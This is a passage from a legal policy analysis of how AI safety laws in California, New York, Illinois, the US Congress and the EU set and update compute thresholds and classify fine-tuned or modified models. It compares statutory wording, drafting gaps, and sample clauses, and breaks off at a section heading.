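An open-weight model can also fall below every existing threshold. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model from September 2025, with 3.8 × 10^24 operations, which is less than half the EU's threshold and about a twenty-sixth of California's. Nobody has shown that this model could cause a catastrophe, but if a model trained with equally little compute could, the American compute thresholds would not cover it.

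### Whether new dangers still appear in the largest models first

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept all this and still argue that new abilities appear first in the largest models. They would say that a law requiring the developers of those models to test for new abilities gives everyone else some warning before those abilities get cheaper to train.

Mertens and colleagues found good evidence for the first part of this. Among the top-scoring models, training compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. The compute used to train the best model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period they studied, far more than the efficiency gains they attributed to methods shared across the field or to any one developer's techniques. Better methods mattered mostly below the frontier, where they let developers build small models that matched older, larger ones.

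Their data end in March 2025, though, and they calculated compute from parameters and training tokens, which leaves out most reinforcement learning. The best model in their final period was GPT-4.5, which they judged inefficient for an OpenAI model. If OpenAI then surpassed it with less compute, as Epoch believes, the next advance at the frontier didn't fit the pattern. Their main test also measured broad knowledge and reasoning, not the ability to help with a weapon.

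More recently, AISI reported that two closed models tested in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. This supports watching the leading developers closely. It is weaker evidence for a training compute threshold, because leading developers also have the best researchers and data, and an entity threshold would have covered the same two companies.

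AISI regards the lag before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. A few months may be enough to patch the most important software systems. Defences against a new pathogen could take years to build, and by then a developer might be able to train a model with the same ability using a small fraction of 10^26 operations.

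## Writing a clause that updates the thresholds

If the compute needed for a capability can fall below a threshold within a year or two, someone needs the power to change the threshold. The table shows who has that power under four measures.

| Measure | Who changes the figures | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, with a board's approval | Compute either way; dollars only with inflation | Yearly from January 2027 |
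| SB 53 | The legislature, on a department's advice | Either way | Yearly advice; no deadline for acting on it |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | Review at least every two years |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Either way | When the Commission finds it necessary |

Suppose that in 2026 a developer uses 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model that matches a 2024 model trained with 10^26. Suppose also that tests had shown the 2024 model could help a novice make a pathogen, so the new one can too. In this example, the compute needed has fallen about 3.3-fold in two years. That is slower than most recent estimates but close to the pace assumed in Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, where efficiency doubles every 16 months.

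### SB 1047 and the fixed cost test

In the text archived by AGORA, SB 1047 required California's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the compute thresholds for training and fine-tuning by January 2027, and every year after that. The updated thresholds were meant to cover models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. Each change needed approval from a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which had seats for industry, the open-source community, academics, and experts on weapons and cybersecurity. If the agency missed the first deadline, the threshold of 10^26 operations would stay in force until it acted.

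The agency could have lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, but the bill still would not have covered the model in the example because it also required training to cost more than $100 million. The agency could not change that figure, which rose each year with California's consumer price index. At the $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million. At those prices, lowering the compute threshold below about 7.2 × 10^25 would have had no further effect, because any model trained with less compute would have cost less than $100 million.

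Nothing similar limited the agency's power to raise the threshold. SB 1047 therefore allowed both changes on paper, but in practice left much more room to narrow the law than to widen it. Tying the dollar figure to consumer prices makes the problem slightly worse, because they usually rise while the price of computing falls. A drafter who joins two tests with "and" should let the agency change both.

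The bill also required the agency to consider how much compute had gone into "covered models" that were likely to cause critical harm. A dangerous model below the threshold is not a covered model, so the agency would have had to consider it under the more general instruction to reflect technological developments. Deleting the word "covered" would have fixed this.

### SB 53's yearly advice

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have given the Attorney General a similar power to update the definition of a large developer by regulation (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The committee's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal of that power among the concessions to opponents. The Department of Technology now makes recommendations every year, and only the legislature can act on them.

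Commentators disagree about which problem the yearly review should solve. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats it as a response to scope creep as more models pass 10^26, which would call for a higher threshold. The Reason Foundation worries more about capable models falling below the threshold, which would call for a lower one.

The statute leans towards Orrick's reading because it directs the department to aim for a definition that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). A 2026 model that matches a 2024 one is not at the frontier, however dangerous it is, so the department would probably not recommend covering it. SB 1047 instead directed its agency to consider risk.

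The department must also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that developers can apply before training. Compute thresholds meet these criteria better than capability tests do. The department must follow a federal definition as far as the act's purposes allow, so a federal decision to raise the threshold would put pressure on California to do the same.

The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology invited public comments until the start of June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. In August the state's tracker, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report filed, and none appears to have been published by late November.

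Even if the legislature acted promptly on the first report, the resulting law would normally not apply until January 2028, because most California statutes take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass. An urgency bill could take effect at once, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

Lawmakers may replace the whole scheme before then. Newsom's office announced recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), including baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Read literally, that would remove the size threshold for those standards. But CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that another recommendation would apply to developers of "large AI systems", a term that would still need a definition.

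### The FRONTIER Act's one-way power

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The Under Secretary must set each one at the level that best covers the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, accounting for advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency.

These instructions conflict with the limit on the power, because better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold. An Under Secretary who concluded that the model in the example posed a catastrophic risk could publish that conclusion, but only Congress could bring the model within the act.

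The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls the rulemaking authority narrow. The Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds, which reassures small developers because no official can bring them into the law by regulation. But the bill sets no maximum, so an Under Secretary who disliked the law could try to raise the thresholds until the law covered almost nobody. A court could strike down an increase that ignored the criteria, although the case might take years.

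According to the same summary, the bill's preemption clause targets state laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Each increase in the federal thresholds could therefore remove developers from the federal rules without returning them to state regulation. A drafter could prevent this by ending preemption for any developer that an increase removes from the act.

A smaller fault in the July text is that section 3(f) identifies the thresholds by lettered subsections of section 2, but section 2 numbers its definitions. A court would probably work out what Congress meant, but the provision that changes a law's scope should not depend on a court's doing so.

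### Delegated acts in the EU

The EU AI Act lets the Commission change its 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a regulation made under authority from the main law. Article 51 mentions algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency, much as the FRONTIER Act does, but it lets the Commission raise or lower the threshold. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission received this power for five years from August 2024, and it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

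The model in the example is above 10^25, so the EU presumes under the current threshold that it poses systemic risk. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a developer could match it with 10^25 operations about a year later, and the presumption would not apply to the new model. The Commission could then lower the threshold or designate that model individually. A delegated act can change the EU's figure without a new statute, so anyone copying it into another law should check the Official Journal first.

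### A share of the largest training run

A statute could also set the threshold as a percentage of the largest known training run:

threshold = s × C_max,

where C_max is the compute used in that run and s is the share. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations and s was 10%, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If the largest run grew fivefold the next year, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^26 without anyone having to vote or make a rule.

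This rule would keep the law focused on the leading developers, which suits the stated aim of SB 53, but it would work badly for a duty to prevent specified harms. The 3 × 10^25 model is below the threshold in the first year and further below it every year after. To cover that model, the share would have to drop from 6% in the first year to 1.2% in the second and 0.24% in the third.

A developer would also need to know how much compute its rivals had used, which companies increasingly keep secret. The company with the largest run is covered whatever figure it reports, so it could understate the figure to lower the threshold and bring smaller competitors under the law. An agency would need the power to check the figure, and it should publish the resulting threshold before the year it applies to.

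### Naming individual models

An agency could instead designate a model by name after seeing evidence that it is dangerous. This is the most direct way to cover the model in the example. The EU already does this for general-purpose models, but SB 1047, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act don't give any agency this power.

Under American drug law, the Attorney General can temporarily ban a new drug by naming it, after at least 30 days' notice. Chemists evaded such bans by changing the molecule slightly, so in 1986 Congress extended the law to substantially similar substances intended for human consumption. A developer could likewise retrain a designated model slightly and release it under a new name. The designation should therefore also cover later versions that keep the dangerous ability.

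Designating developers by name works better as a supplement to a threshold than as a replacement for one, because designation comes late by design. If a developer has already published a model's weights, designation cannot bring the copies back, though it can require care over the developer's next release.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces the legislature to return to the question, but its effect depends on what expires. If the whole duty of care expires, opponents can end it just by blocking a new bill until that date. If only the threshold expires and the duty then applies to every developer, opponents have a reason to negotiate a replacement, but if the legislature deadlocks, the duty would cover everyone from Birch to a student.

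A fallback figure is a better compromise. Suppose a law passed in 2024 had set the threshold at 10^26 until the end of 2025 and at 10^25 after that, unless the legislature chose another figure. It would have covered the 3 × 10^25 model in 2026 even if the legislature had done nothing. Under SB 1047's fallback, by contrast, inaction would have kept the old figure in place.

### Objections to flexible thresholds

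Developers object that they cannot plan if the threshold keeps moving. A company might begin a long training run that the law does not cover and become covered halfway through. SB 1047 left this possible because it fixed the price of compute at the start of training but did not say that the compute threshold in force on that date would continue to apply. If the threshold had later been lowered, the law could have covered a finished model whose developer could no longer write a safety protocol before training.

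The FRONTIER Act handles timing better because a change takes effect at least 180 days after publication and applies only to obligations that arise from then on. A drafter could go further and exempt models already in training from the duties that apply before training, while still requiring developers to take care when releasing them.

Others object that an agency should not decide who is bound by a law. Courts share some of this concern, and require Congress to give an agency an intelligible principle and California's legislature to settle the fundamental policy questions itself. An instruction to cover models that pose a significant risk of specified harms, within a fixed range of compute, should satisfy both requirements. A range also addresses the political objection better than a power to move the threshold in only one direction, because it limits how far an official can widen or narrow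 the law.

Leaving every change to the legislature avoids that objection but risks delay. The draft of the California policy report, quoted in BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*, called for thresholds that lawmakers could readily update "to avoid ossification". LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on the draft, supports this recommendation. SB 53 requires an annual study of the problem, but the legislature can ignore the results.

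Congress handled a similar problem, closing military bases, by letting an expert proposal take effect unless legislators stopped it. Once the President had approved a commission's list, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against them within 45 days. The EU's objection procedure is similar, except that the European Parliament can block a delegated act on its own. Congress cannot give one chamber that power, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that overriding an executive decision requires both chambers and presentation to the President.

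### A sample clause

An updating clause for a duty of care might read:

1. The agency shall review the compute threshold every year and may set it anywhere from 10^25 to 10^27 operations.
2. The agency shall choose the figure that best covers models posing a significant risk of critical harm, whether or not they are the most advanced models of the day.
3. The agency may lower any dollar threshold that would exclude such a model.
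4. A lower threshold applies only to models whose training begins at least 180 days after the agency publishes it. A higher threshold does not release a model that this act already covers.
5. After notice and an opportunity to respond, the agency may designate a model below the threshold. The developer's duties begin on the date that the designation states.

Item 4 would have let the agency cover the example model if the agency had lowered the threshold to 2 × 10^25 during 2025 and training had begun late enough. If the agency acted only after seeing the finished model, it would have to use item 5. The second sentence of item 4 keeps the 2024 model covered as newer models overtake it.

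Even the lower limit of 10^25 would be too high for this capability after about another year of threefold gains. The legislature should therefore give the range an expiry date, after which a lower range applies by default.

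## Fine-tuned models under SB 1047

Many companies start from someone else's model and train it further, which makes a compute threshold harder to apply because the scope clause must also define when the result counts as a new model. Under SB 1047, a large enough fine-tune produced a new covered model, and whoever did the fine-tuning took on a developer's duties. Other modified versions were "covered model derivatives" and remained the original developer's responsibility.

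The line between the two classes moved three times during 2024. Read literally, the final wording leaves most fine-tuned models in neither class, which looks like a drafting error.

### How the line moved

The early drafts of SB 1047 defined a derivative model as any copy of another model, modified or not, or a combination of a model with other software. The only exception was for models trained entirely independently. A company could have taken a published model and trained it for ten times as long as the original developer had, and the result would still have been a derivative, exempt from most of the bill's requirements. The original developer, however, had to consider what people might do with derivatives of its model before releasing it.

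At the town hall where he announced the $100 million test, Senator Wiener promised that developers would not be liable once someone else had significantly fine-tuned their model, Transformer reported. The amended text of 5 June defined "significantly" as using more than 25% of the compute used to train the original model. Fine-tuners can't calculate that threshold without knowing the original training compute, so the text also required developers who allowed fine-tuning to supply the information needed to check it.

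That version lasted about two weeks. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, pointed out that a derivative didn't have to belong to a different company. A developer could train a model, copy it unchanged to other machines and claim that the copy was exempt. The committee's amendments made developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives. They also replaced the 25% threshold with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations.

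The committee had doubts about the fixed threshold too, because people can change a model's behaviour with far less training. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI says its models begin to behave differently after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one for every 65 million used to train GPT-4. Yet the original developer of a 10^26 model would have been responsible for fine-tunes that used up to nearly a third as much compute as the original training. The committee wasn't sure this was possible, and its remedy was to let a state agency change the threshold later.

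In August, Wiener added a cost test. Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with less than $10 million of compute would not be a developer and would have no obligations. No agency could change that figure. The aim was to reassure the open-source community, whose members often build on large published models.

The table uses the dates of the amended texts in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024).

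| Text | When a fine-tuned model stopped being a derivative |
|---|---|
| Before June | No stated point |
| 5 June | Above 25% of the original training compute |
| 20 June | At 3 × 10^25 operations |
| 19 August | At 3 × 10^25 operations, if they cost more than $10 million |

### The definitions in the passed text

The bill as passed defines fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". This covers training on a few hundred examples of polite answers as well as months of further pretraining. It probably also covers reinforcement learning, but it doesn't seem to cover changes that involve no new data, such as averaging the weights with another model's or rounding them so the model runs on cheaper chips.

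A covered model derivative is any of four things:

| Kind of derivative | Example |
|---|---|
| An unmodified copy | Alder's published weights on Birch's server |
| A copy changed by means other than fine-tuning | A copy whose refusals someone removed by editing the weights directly |
| A copy fine-tuned with at most 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million | A version that a company spent $14 million adapting to legal work |
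| A copy combined with other software | A research assistant with web search |

The bill defined a developer as a person who performs the "initial training" of a covered model. Fine-tuning counted as initial training only if its compute and cost exceeded the thresholds for a new covered model. A company planning a fine-tune that large would have had to write its safety protocol before it began, just like a company training from scratch. Someone who made only a derivative would have had no duties as a developer.

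Calvin says that one person had to do the full amount of fine-tuning. Otherwise a small firm could become a developer by adding a little training to an open-weight model that others had already fine-tuned heavily. The rule also allows three firms to add 2 × 10^25 operations each, one after another, without any of them becoming a developer. Calvin expected the common law to stop people from coordinating their runs to evade the rule. The bill's definition of "person" also helps prevent this, because it includes a "group of persons acting in concert". Firms that built on each other's work without coordinating would still not be covered.

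The bill is less clear about someone who fine-tunes a model that falls just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 4 × 10^25. The base model was never a covered model, so the special rule for large fine-tunes doesn't apply. The combined training is 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the main threshold, but neither company exceeded it alone. The bill doesn't say whether to add the two amounts or, if so, which company is the developer.

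The definitions also conflict at the compute threshold. A fine-tune that uses exactly 3 × 10^25 operations and costs more than $10 million is both a covered model and a derivative. Whoever made it is not a developer, because the definition of developer requires more than that number of operations. A fine-tune is unlikely to use exactly that number, but the mismatch suggests that the drafters didn't check the definitions against each other very closely.

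### Three fine-tunes of one model

Suppose Alder has trained a covered model and published the weights, and three other companies fine-tune it. The table converts between operations and dollars assuming, as before, $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation.

| Operations | Cost | Class under the passed text |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 × 10^23 | $1 million | Neither, on a literal reading |
| 10^25 | $14 million | Derivative |
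| 4 × 10^25 | $56 million | New covered model |

The company that uses 4 × 10^25 operations passes both tests, so it becomes a developer with its own protocol, audits and duty of reasonable care. If a company uses only 10^25 operations, it makes a derivative and has no duties. This second company's position depends partly on the price of computing, because if a chip-hour cost less than $1.44, its fine-tune would cost less than $10 million and fall into the same class as the $1 million one.

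Under the August text of SB 1047, a fine-tuned model is a derivative of a covered model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so the $1 million fine-tune is not a derivative. People generally seem to have expected it to be one. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to that text, describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model.

### The gap for cheap fine-tunes

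Taken literally, the two definitions divide fine-tuned models like this:

| Compute used in fine-tuning | Cost of $10 million or less | Cost above $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 × 10^25 | Neither | Derivative |
| Above 3 × 10^25 | Neither | New covered model |

In practice, almost all fine-tunes belong in the left-hand column. Birch's chemistry version of Alder's model, for example, might have cost a few thousand dollars.

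The official enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), has the same wording as AGORA's archived copy, so the wording is not a transcription mistake. The bill also repeats the cost condition in the version of the provision that would have applied from 2027.

The $10 million condition was probably added to the definition of a derivative by accident. Foley & Lardner's (2024) summary of the July text lists copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations as derivatives and mentions no minimum cost. The August amendments then put nearly identical words about $10 million into both definitions. Those words protect small companies in the definition of a covered model, but in the definition of a derivative they only release the original developer from its duties over most modified versions, since the maker of a derivative had no duties anyway. If deliberate, this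 would have been one of the largest concessions in the August amendments, yet Calvin's overview doesn't mention it.

Nobody seems to have publicly pointed out this gap in the definition. In his *Guide to SB 1047*, a clause-by-clause reading of the August text, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the original developer was responsible for fine-tunes costing less than $10 million. The legislature almost certainly meant that, but it isn't in the definition. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, described fine-tuned derivatives as those that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations worth more than $10 million, but that is the definition of a new covered model.

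A court could try to fill the gap with another part of the derivative definition. A fine-tuned model is not an unmodified copy. It could count as a copy with changes "unrelated to fine-tuning", but only if someone had also made a change of that kind, such as giving it access to a database. Oddly, removing a model's refusals by editing the weights directly therefore creates a derivative however little the edit costs, but getting the same effect from a $1,000 fine-tune does not.

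The provision on copies combined with other software looks more promising. It would make Cedar's research assistant in the nerve-agent story a derivative, but Birch's weights alone would probably remain in the gap. All weights need some software to run, so if that software were enough, every working copy would be a derivative, including the $56 million fine-tune that the bill treats as a new covered model. Courts avoid readings that make other parts of a statute pointless, so a judge would probably require something more substantial, such as Cedar's search tool.

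Birch's version arguably also counts as a covered model under the main definition. It contains the results of all Alder's training, so it could pass that definition's compute and cost tests on its own, with Alder as its developer. This reading would stop Alder from spending $50,000 to fine-tune its own model and claiming that the result was exempt, a tactic much like the one the Assembly committee had tried to prevent in June. However, it would also make every copy and every fine-tune a covered model, so the bill would not need a separate class of derivatives.

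If none of these readings worked, a judge could correct the mistake. In *People v. Skinner* (1985), the California Supreme Court read "and" as "or" in a ballot measure on the insanity defence, because the literal wording would have abolished a long-established test that voters had probably meant to restore. The drafting history of SB 1047 supports a similar correction. But a developer facing a large penalty would argue that it was entitled to rely on the words of the statute, and the case could take years.

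Cheap fine-tunes would have affected Alder's duties under the bill even on the literal reading. Alder's safety protocol had to describe how its tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications, which include fine-tuning of any size. Alder also could not release its model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would "materially enable" a critical harm. A model that anyone can turn into a weapons adviser for a few thousand dollars arguably poses that risk before anyone modifies it. The gap would have mattered more for duties concerning the derivatives themselves, such as taking care that people could trace a derivative's actions back to it.

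Deleting the cost condition from the derivative definition would close most of the gap, but would still leave out any fine-tune that used more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost $10 million or less. No such fine-tune exists at the prices assumed here, because 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million. Mowshowitz expected that cost to fall below $10 million by January 2027. That looks too early, because the fall would take about three and a half years at the recent 49% yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar.

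A safer definition would be "a copy of a covered model that has been fine-tuned, unless the result is itself a covered model". It leaves no gap or overlap between the two classes and stays correct if an agency later changes one of the figures.

### Why a fixed amount of compute means less over time

In June, the legislature tried two compute thresholds for fine-tuned models: a quarter of the base model's training compute, and a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. These were nearly the same for the smallest covered models, since a quarter of 10^26 operations is 2.5 × 10^25. The two thresholds are equal for a base model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the gap widens quickly for larger models.

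| Compute used to train the base model | 3 × 10^25 as a share of it | A quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 30% | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 6% | 1.25 × 10^26 |
| 10^27 | 3% | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 5 × 10^27 | 0.6% | 1.25 × 10^27 |

A larger model takes more operations to process each token, so a fixed amount of compute can train it on fewer tokens. By the standard formula, 3 × 10^25 operations can train a 500-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion additional tokens, which is comparable to a full pretraining run. The same compute can train a 5-trillion-parameter model on only 1 trillion additional tokens.

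The same amount of fine-tuning may also add less ability to a model trained with more compute. If capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, adding 3 × 10^25 operations to a 10^26 model improves it about nine times as much as adding them to a 10^27 model. This ratio is only a rough guide because it treats fine-tuning as more of the same training, and a well-chosen round of reinforcement learning could achieve far more.

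Under a fixed threshold, a fine-tuner could eventually count as the developer of a model it had barely changed. The agency could have raised the threshold each year, but the same figure would have applied to both small and large base models.

A percentage threshold has the opposite problem. Under the 25% rule, a company could have spent about $280 million adding 2 × 10^26 operations to a 10^27 model and had no duties, because the result would have counted as a derivative. The added compute is twice the amount that brought a new model under the bill.

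Neither threshold measures danger. Ten trillion tokens is 50 million times the amount that the Assembly committee thought could start to change a model's behaviour. Removing a model's refusals takes very little training, while teaching it a new skill usually takes much more. The number of operations isn't a reliable guide to danger, because a large fine-tune can be harmless and a small one dangerous.

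A fixed amount of compute is still a reasonable way to decide whether a fine-tuner should have duties of its own, because a company that can pay for 4 × 10^25 operations can pay for safety tests. But it works poorly for deciding whether the original developer should stop being responsible. If the base model took 10^27 operations and the fine-tuner used 4 × 10^25, the original developer did 96% of the training. A drafter could keep the original developer responsible until the fine-tuner's share was much larger.

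## Modified models under the EU rules and later US laws

SB 1047 treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model once the fine-tuning passed a fixed amount of compute. Later rules dropped that fixed threshold. The European Commission compares the compute a modifier adds with the compute used to train the original model. The California, New York and Illinois laws and the FRONTIER Act add the two amounts together, but their wording is unclear about whether a modifier has to count compute that another company used.

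### The EU's one-third rule

The EU AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", which is roughly whoever develops a model and places it on the EU market under their own name. A recital recognises that someone can fine-tune an existing model into a new one, but the act doesn't specify when that happens. The European Commission filled the gap in section 3.2 of its July 2025 guidelines. A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is

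modification compute > ⅓ × original training compute.

The Commission chose a relative test because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. By the standard formula, training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes 6 × P × D operations, and training it on M more tokens takes 6 × P × M. Dividing the second figure by the first leaves M ÷ D, so the size of the model cancels out. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, a modifier becomes a provider after about 5 trillion more, whether the model has ten billion parameters or a trillion. (Reinforcement learning fits this less neatly, because the model also uses compute to generate its attempts.)

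The EU's proportional threshold avoids one fault of SB 1047's fixed threshold, which allowed less extra training relative to the base model as models grew. But it has the same weakness as the 25% rule that California's legislature tried and dropped. A company could add 3 × 10^26 operations of training to a 10^27-operation model without becoming a provider, although that is 30 times the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

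The rule covers very few companies at present, as the European Commission intends. Its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". The rule also never applies to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that further training by that provider or on its behalf is part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release.

The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind companies or courts. It has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent model providers their first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

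The one-third rule seems not to have changed in 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) were still in their original version in May. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change for modifiers in the Digital Omnibus, the law that amended the AI Act in July. However, the firm gives two conflicting 2026 dates for the guidelines, so a drafter should check for a newer version before copying the figure.

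### When the original figure is unknown

A modifier may have no way to learn or estimate how much compute the original developer used. In that case the Commission replaces the unknown figure with one of its own thresholds:

| Original model | Modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | A third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations |
| Other general-purpose model | A third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations |

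The substitute can be far stricter than the main rule. If the original training took 5 × 10^26 operations, a modifier who knows this can add up to about 1.7 × 10^26 without becoming a provider. One who doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it can add only a fiftieth as much. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore cause companies that build on its model to become providers after adding much less compute. SB 1047's June 2024 draft dealt with the same problem by requiring the original developer to supply the information.

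Even a published figure may be approximate, because the guidelines accept estimates with a 30% margin of error. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24 operations, the true number could be anywhere from 6.3 to 11.7 × 10^24. The true one-third threshold would then be between 2.1 and 3.9 × 10^24, and a modifier whose compute fell in that range could not be sure whether it had exceeded the threshold.

### What the modifier owes

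When a modifier becomes a provider, its technical documentation only has to describe the modification, and its copyright policy and summary of training data only have to cover the data it added. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model often doesn't know what went into the original training, so it could hardly document more.

The duties are heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The guidelines limit the documentation and copyright duties to the modification, but they don't limit these heavier duties in the same way. That makes sense, because testing whether a modification helps someone make a nerve agent requires testing the modified model.

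The Commission imposes these duties because it considers that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the model's systemic risk. This reasoning resembles negligence law, but foreseeability depends on more than compute. Alder might easily foresee that a small fine-tune like Birch's would remove its model's refusals, and might have no idea what a much larger one would do.

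A modifier can also turn a model without systemic risk, in the legal sense, into one with it. Under an annex to the guidelines, the compute behind any reused weights counts toward the new model's total. Suppose the original model took 8 × 10^24 operations and the modifier adds 3 × 10^24. The modifier has added 38%, so it is a provider, and the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the threshold for systemic risk.

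If the modifier adds only 2.5 × 10^24 operations, the total is still above 10^25, but the addition is 31% of the original, just below the one-third threshold. Based on compute alone, the modified model is presumed to have systemic risk, but the modifier is not its provider. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, since the one-third threshold is only an indicator. A similar problem arises if three companies each add 30% in turn, because the guidelines have no rule for a chain of modifiers.

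A legislature that uses the one-third rule in a duty of care would be borrowing a test that the Commission designed only for the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines do not apply to EU liability law, which has its own rules on modified products.

### How the American laws add up compute

In the text of SB 53 published by the legal research site Counsel Stack, a developer counts the original training run toward the threshold of 10^26 operations, along with any later reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or "other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". New York's amended RAISE Act has the same counting clause, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an engrossed text of SB 315 that predates the signed act.

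The clause works well when one company does all the training. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^25 operations, releases the model, and then adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning still crosses the threshold. The outcome is much less clear when a different company does the later training.

On one reading, the original developer's compute counts toward the modifier's total. The clause includes "the original training run" without specifying whose it was, and a "preceding foundation model" could be any developer's. The definition also concerns how much compute went into the model, and a model's abilities don't depend on who paid for that compute.

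On the other reading, each company counts only its own compute. The words "the developer" suggest that the legislature had in mind a single company that trains a model and then improves it. This reading also avoids a result that the legislature can hardly have wanted. If modifiers also had to count the original developer's compute, a student who spent $100 fine-tuning a published model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would have trained a frontier model. So would Birch, which would then have to publish a transparency report before releasing its chemistry model.

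A separate test in SB 53 protects both of them. It defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Birch used a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power, so even if its model is a frontier model, Birch is probably not a frontier developer. A lawyer could reply that the original run counts toward Birch's total, because this test refers back to the definition of a frontier model, which includes that run. But it would be odd to say that Birch used computing power that Alder bought and used before Birch was involved.

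The Illinois text and the FRONTIER Act leave out those words. Illinois defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition. If "using" describes what this person did, the result is the same as in California. If it describes only the model, Birch is covered. Illinois copied much of SB 53 closely, so a court might treat the change as deliberate, although the drafters may only have been simplifying a clumsy sentence.

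### Two modified models compared

Two examples make the readings easier to compare. In the first, a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another company modifies it with 2 × 10^25 more. In the second, the original training takes 5 × 10^26 operations and the modifier adds 3 × 10^25. At the prices assumed earlier, the modifiers spend about $28 million and $42 million, respectively. The table shows whether each rule covers the modifier.

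| Rule | 9 × 10^25, then 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26, then 3 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| American clause, inheriting compute | Yes: total is 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes: total is 5.3 × 10^26 |
| American clause, own compute only | No | No |
| SB 53's test of what the person used | Probably not | Probably not |
| EU, original figure known | No: adds 22% | No: adds 6% |
| EU, original figure unknown | Yes | Yes |
| SB 1047 | Unclear | No, but only just |

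SB 1047 was unclear in the first case because it had no rule for a large fine-tune of a model below its main threshold. In the second case, slightly more training would have made the modifier a developer under the bill.

In the second case, the American laws already cover the original developer, whether or not they cover the modifier. The first case is more worrying because the finished model took more than 10^26 operations, but neither company is a frontier developer if each counts only its own operations. Two companies could reach this result by accident or by agreeing to divide the work.

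Letting modifiers inherit the original model's compute closes that gap but also covers every student who fine-tunes a large open-weight model. A drafter could avoid both results by counting all the compute in the model, whoever used it, and placing the duty on the company whose training takes the total past the threshold. This would cover the modifier who falls into the gap, but not the student. The clause would need a minimum for the modifier's own compute, perhaps 10^25 operations, so that a tiny fine-tune of a model just below the threshold did not trigger the duty.

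That rule would miss a company that heavily retrains a model already above the threshold, for example by adding 5 × 10^26 operations to a model whose original training used the same amount. The EU's one-third test could cover this case. Both tests require the modifier to know how much compute the original training used, so the statute should also require the original developer to disclose it.

### "Substantial modification" in the FRONTIER Act

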